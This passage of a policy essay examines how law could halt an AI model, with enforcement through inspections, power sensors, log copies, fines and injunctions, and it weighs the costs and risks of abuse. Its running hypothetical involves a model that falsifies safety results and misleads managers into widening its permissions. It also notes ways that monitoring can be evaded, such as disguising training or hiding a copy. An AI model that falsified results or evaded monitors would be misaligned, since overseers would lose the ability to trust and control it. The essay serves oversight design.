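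The model should stay off during that week. In comments on a proposed framework for testing models before release, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that the government's evaluator couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Such a rule rewards a developer for slowing the evaluator down. If the model is off until the hearing, the company has a strong reason to produce its logs quickly.

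Even a week may be too long to wait for an official's first decision. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a faster procedure for a possible government project to build AI that matches humans at everything. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a duty officer. More senior people would have to approve each extension of the halt, starting with a written justification within the hour. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line.

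A cleared overseer could have a similar power to suspend a model's research permissions for 24 hours. Losing one model for a day wouldn't shut down a company's research, and the suspension would give the overseer time to reach an official.

### What the company has to stop

| Order | What ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Further training of the model and its successors | The model can still write code and design experiments |
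| Stop research use | The model's coding, experiments and safety grading | Supervised study of the model, and any customer use |
| Stop all use | Everything the model does | Storage of its weights and logs |

For the company in the earlier hypothetical, the best fit is an order against research use of the model, combined with a hold on any successor that relied on its results. If the order only stopped training, the model could still falsify results for other projects. Stopping all use would prevent researchers from finding out why it falsified them. The FRONTIER Act would allow the recommended combination, since an order can apply to particular purposes or depend on whether specified safeguards are in place.

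Lifland and colleagues propose broader versions for the whole industry. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving models, enforced by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A later stage might reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety work whose code and results the company publishes, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Embedded auditors would check the shares. They would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company won't want to label a breakthrough as safety work if it must then publish it for its rivals to see.

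Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If Anthropic had finished training Mythos on the day staff first got access in February, it would have had to wait until late November to use the model for research. One reader objected that it would be hard to say when a model's training ends, and so when the nine months begin. The idea is still useful when a halt covers a single model, because the company could return to an older model that people understand better.

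### Checking that the model has stopped

An inspector would have to check that staff and software had stopped using the model, that no copy was running elsewhere, and that the company wasn't using the model's work to build a successor.

Records are the easiest evidence to collect. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer uses and how it divides this between training models and running them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 methods for enforcing a treaty against some AI research, several of which would suit a domestic halt. One is to make companies keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over whatever inspectors request. Scher considers this more palatable than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. In the hypothetical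 case, the model might be able to edit the records, so copies should go automatically to storage that neither the model nor the company controls.

Sensors can check some of the records. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had shown that automatic classification works against operators who disguise their work. For a later study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to one AI chip's power supply and recorded the current during permitted work. Software that learned only from those recordings then caught every episode in which the chip secretly switched to training, usually within seconds.

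The method can also fail without warning. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making the first recordings, the software may learn to treat training as normal. Kimpson used a single chip and a very small model, and didn't test whether the electrical current reveals which model is running. This limitation is serious because a model writing research code does the same kind of computing as one answering customers' questions. Sensors that measure current could help enforce an order against training, but probably not yet an order against research use.

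Inspectors need to see a model's prompts and answers to learn what it is working on. Software could scan them for AI research and report only violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Scher notes that companies already scan for banned uses and could fairly easily add another. They would find it much harder to prove to an outsider that the scanner checks everything. A second AI could also review all new code, provided the halted model hadn't helped build that second AI.

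*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests monitoring the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world, which is simpler than monitoring every chip. This might catch engineers who use a halted model from their desks, but it could miss research the model does entirely inside the data centre.

On-site inspectors would catch more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. The US government has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites a stricter precedent in American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. A halt order could likewise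 let researchers study the halted model only with an inspector present.

As a last resort, inspectors could have a facility's power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because an operator can switch off the whole facility from one point. But *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this also stops all the computers' useful work. The company's customers as well as its researchers would lose service, so an official would hesitate to do this over one internal model.

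A hidden copy is the hardest thing to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Useful research can need far less computing power. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half needed less than eight H100s provide.

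This is less of a problem for a domestic halt than for a treaty, because inspectors would know the company, its staff and its cloud suppliers. The company would also need many people to keep a violation secret. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the best ways to find covert projects, and points to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. At those rates, if a company paid $450 million for ignoring a halt for 45 days, an informant could receive $45 million to $135 million.

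Inspectors can do little to stop researchers from using ideas they got from a model before it was halted. The model may already have suggested the method its successor needs, and researchers can use that method from memory.

Some of the technical gaps may close. The Institute for Progress wants the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to work with companies on verification tools and coordinate efforts to build a fully verifiable data centre. For now, enforcing a halt on research use would depend mostly on raw logs, resident inspectors and employees willing to talk.

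### What disobedience would cost

Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day for one violation is about 5 percent of that daily revenue, and the AI Kill Switch Act's $20 million is about 11 percent. A company might decide that even fines this large were worth paying.

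Suppose a company with Anthropic's revenue ignored a halt order for two months to protect its lead. At $10 million a day, it would owe about $600 million. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, so the fine would be less than 1 percent of annual revenue, or less than 2 percent at $20 million a day. Because only part of revenue is profit, sales would have to rise by more than the fine to cover it. But executives who think the winner will take most of the market may expect to gain far more than that. They would also allow for the chance that nobody finds out. With even odds of detection, a $10 million fine costs $5 million on average.

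The same fine would leave a laboratory with no sales and $1 billion in the bank out of money in 100 days. Congress could treat both more evenly by charging a share of revenue or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, as the EU does.

It should also look again at an exception in the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company might claim that a copy left running was such a defect and avoid up to $600 million in fines.

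Prison differs from a financial penalty because an executive can't pass a sentence on to shareholders. It also threatens the engineers who would have to keep the model running, and some of them would refuse. Scher suggests requiring at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no banned work is going on. He doubts this would stop a highly competent cheat. But if a false statement were a crime, a company doing banned work would have to find at least five people willing to risk prosecution.

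Criminal cases take years, however, and a court injunction can work much faster. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the court to order compliance once the Attorney General shows that a company has broken an emergency order or is about to. The Attorney General wouldn't have to prove irreparable harm, as people seeking injunctions usually must, and the company couldn't use the case to challenge the validity of a final order. A judge can punish continued disobedience as contempt of court, raising the fines until the company complies or jailing those responsible.

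Only the Attorney General could ask for that injunction, which leaves a political appointee in control, as with criminal referrals. Congress could let the overseer ask for it if the Attorney General did nothing within a few days.

### When the halt should end

The FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 and 90 days are sensible, but each renewal requires the Secretary to prove again that the danger is imminent. That burden is fair at first, when the company may have done nothing wrong. After a judge has found that a model falsified safety results, the company should have to show that it has fixed the problem, because it holds most of the evidence. The NSA similarly bears the burden when it asks the surveillance court to renew its permissions.

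The company should be able to appeal immediately and to apply to have the halt lifted as soon as it has a fix. The order should state a test the company can pass, such as repeating the falsified experiments without the model's help. If researchers can't explain the model's behaviour after several months, the judge could let them keep studying it but maintain the ban on using it for research.

### The hypothetical company and its falsified results

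Publishing the report might embarrass the company's leaders, but they could redact it and keep using the model while they argued about the draft. They could also manage without government contracts. Prosecutors would need a lie or some other crime to charge. A new is-informed letter like the one in June might force foreign staff to stop using the model, but American staff could take over their work. California might fine the company up to $1 million for failing to report the deception. The European Commission would have to establish that its law applied before it could act.

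Only two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, come close to stopping the model. But false figures alone might not meet the FRONTIER Act's test, and the AI Kill Switch Act may not cover an internal model.

Under a law that met the requirements above, the overseer would take the summaries and raw logs to an official on the first day. The official would suspend the model's research permissions that evening, and staff would go back to an older model. Within a week, a judge would compare a sample of the summaries with the logs and hear the company argue that closer monitoring was enough. The judge would probably let a small team study the model under inspection and hold back any successor until other people had repeated its safety tests. Leaders who still believed the danger was small would risk prison if they acted on that belief.

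### The same findings in a government project

Now suppose an intelligence agency trained the model and the overseer was a congressional committee. The committee could ask the Senate to publish the findings over the President's objection, but the Senate is not known to have ever voted to do so. The committee could also refer the matter to the Justice Department, but the department's lawyers might already have approved the project.

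The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't help. It applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which fits a spy agency poorly, and it excludes risks from lawful federal activity. The Commerce Secretary would also be giving orders to another part of the President's administration. If the agency disobeyed, a fine would only move public money between government accounts.

Congress has more power over a government project because it controls the project's budget, but passing a law takes time, and after *Chadha* Congress can't leave the decision to a committee. It could avoid both problems by passing a law in advance that provided money only while a court certified that the project was meeting its safety conditions. If the certificate lapsed, spending on the model would become illegal without Congress having to vote again.

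Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. A supermajority of the board would have to approve a model's internal use, and the board would vote again before the model received wider permissions. In the hypothetical case, managers widened the model's permissions because of false figures. A board that saw only those figures might have done the same, so it would need its own access to the raw logs. Because the President could probably fire the board's members, it might work better as an adviser to the court.

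### Automatic or discretionary halts

An automatic rule takes effect when a specified event occurs, whatever an official thinks. A company can plan for it, and a President can't easily use it to spare a friend or single out an enemy. But it may stop a safe model or miss a dangerous one. A nine-month waiting period, for example, would do nothing about an older model that had learned to deceive its users. Companies would also design their models and tests to stay just outside the rule.

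Discretion lets an official respond to surprises, which are common in AI, but the official may be slow, frightened or partisan. A reasonable compromise is to make the first few days of a halt automatic once an overseer has documented one of the listed facts, and to leave any extension to a judge. Officials would then have little chance to bury a finding, and a badly drafted trigger would halt the company's internal AI use for days rather than months.

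### The cost of a mistaken halt

Halting the wrong model could make AI less safe. Companies use their best models to look for flaws in other models, and some safety problems appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need those systems to study them. The Institute for Progress adds that slower AI progress could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. It still supports preparing to slow the most dangerous research, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

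METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. By a rough estimate, a 45-day halt that returned a company like that to older models and its earlier speed would set it back about three weeks. That would hurt the company in a close race, but it could recover.

The company's rivals would keep working during those weeks, and they might be more reckless. Companies that voluntarily give overseers access are also the most likely to get caught, so a halt power could penalize the cautious ones. The Institute for Progress warns against rules that systematically put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Requiring every frontier developer to give overseers access would reduce this problem within the United States.

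A halt wouldn't apply in China. When an interviewer asked Vice President Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American companies' models and could steal their secrets. That is only partly reassuring, because Chinese companies also do their own research and would narrow the gap during a long national pause. But competition from China is a much weaker objection to stopping one model at one company for six weeks.

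### Preventing abuse

In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, and fears for protected speech. The Center for American Progress, on the political left, has similar worries but would give the executive branch a clear, temporary power to restrict models. Whichever law an official uses, it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

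Disclosure is the hardest of these to apply to an internal model, because the evidence might show others how to evade monitoring. The government could still publish the company's name, the legal grounds and the expiry date within days, and give the evidence to the judge and the relevant committees. After *Chadha*, Congress could override a halt only by passing a law, which a President who supported the halt could veto. Congress might do better to set a maximum length, perhaps a year, after which only a new law could continue the halt.

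A staff member who wanted a rival to win could also abuse the system by triggering false alarms, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse requires senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. Inspectors could misuse what they learn. Scher warns that governments could use the tools for monitoring researchers to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research.

Congress should also limit what officials can demand in exchange for lifting a halt. In June, Anthropic got its models back after making promises about future ones, including early government access to some. Those promises may have been sensible, but an official with the same power could demand changes to a model's political answers. If the law allowed only conditions that addressed the overseer's finding, the company could ask a judge to strike out any others.
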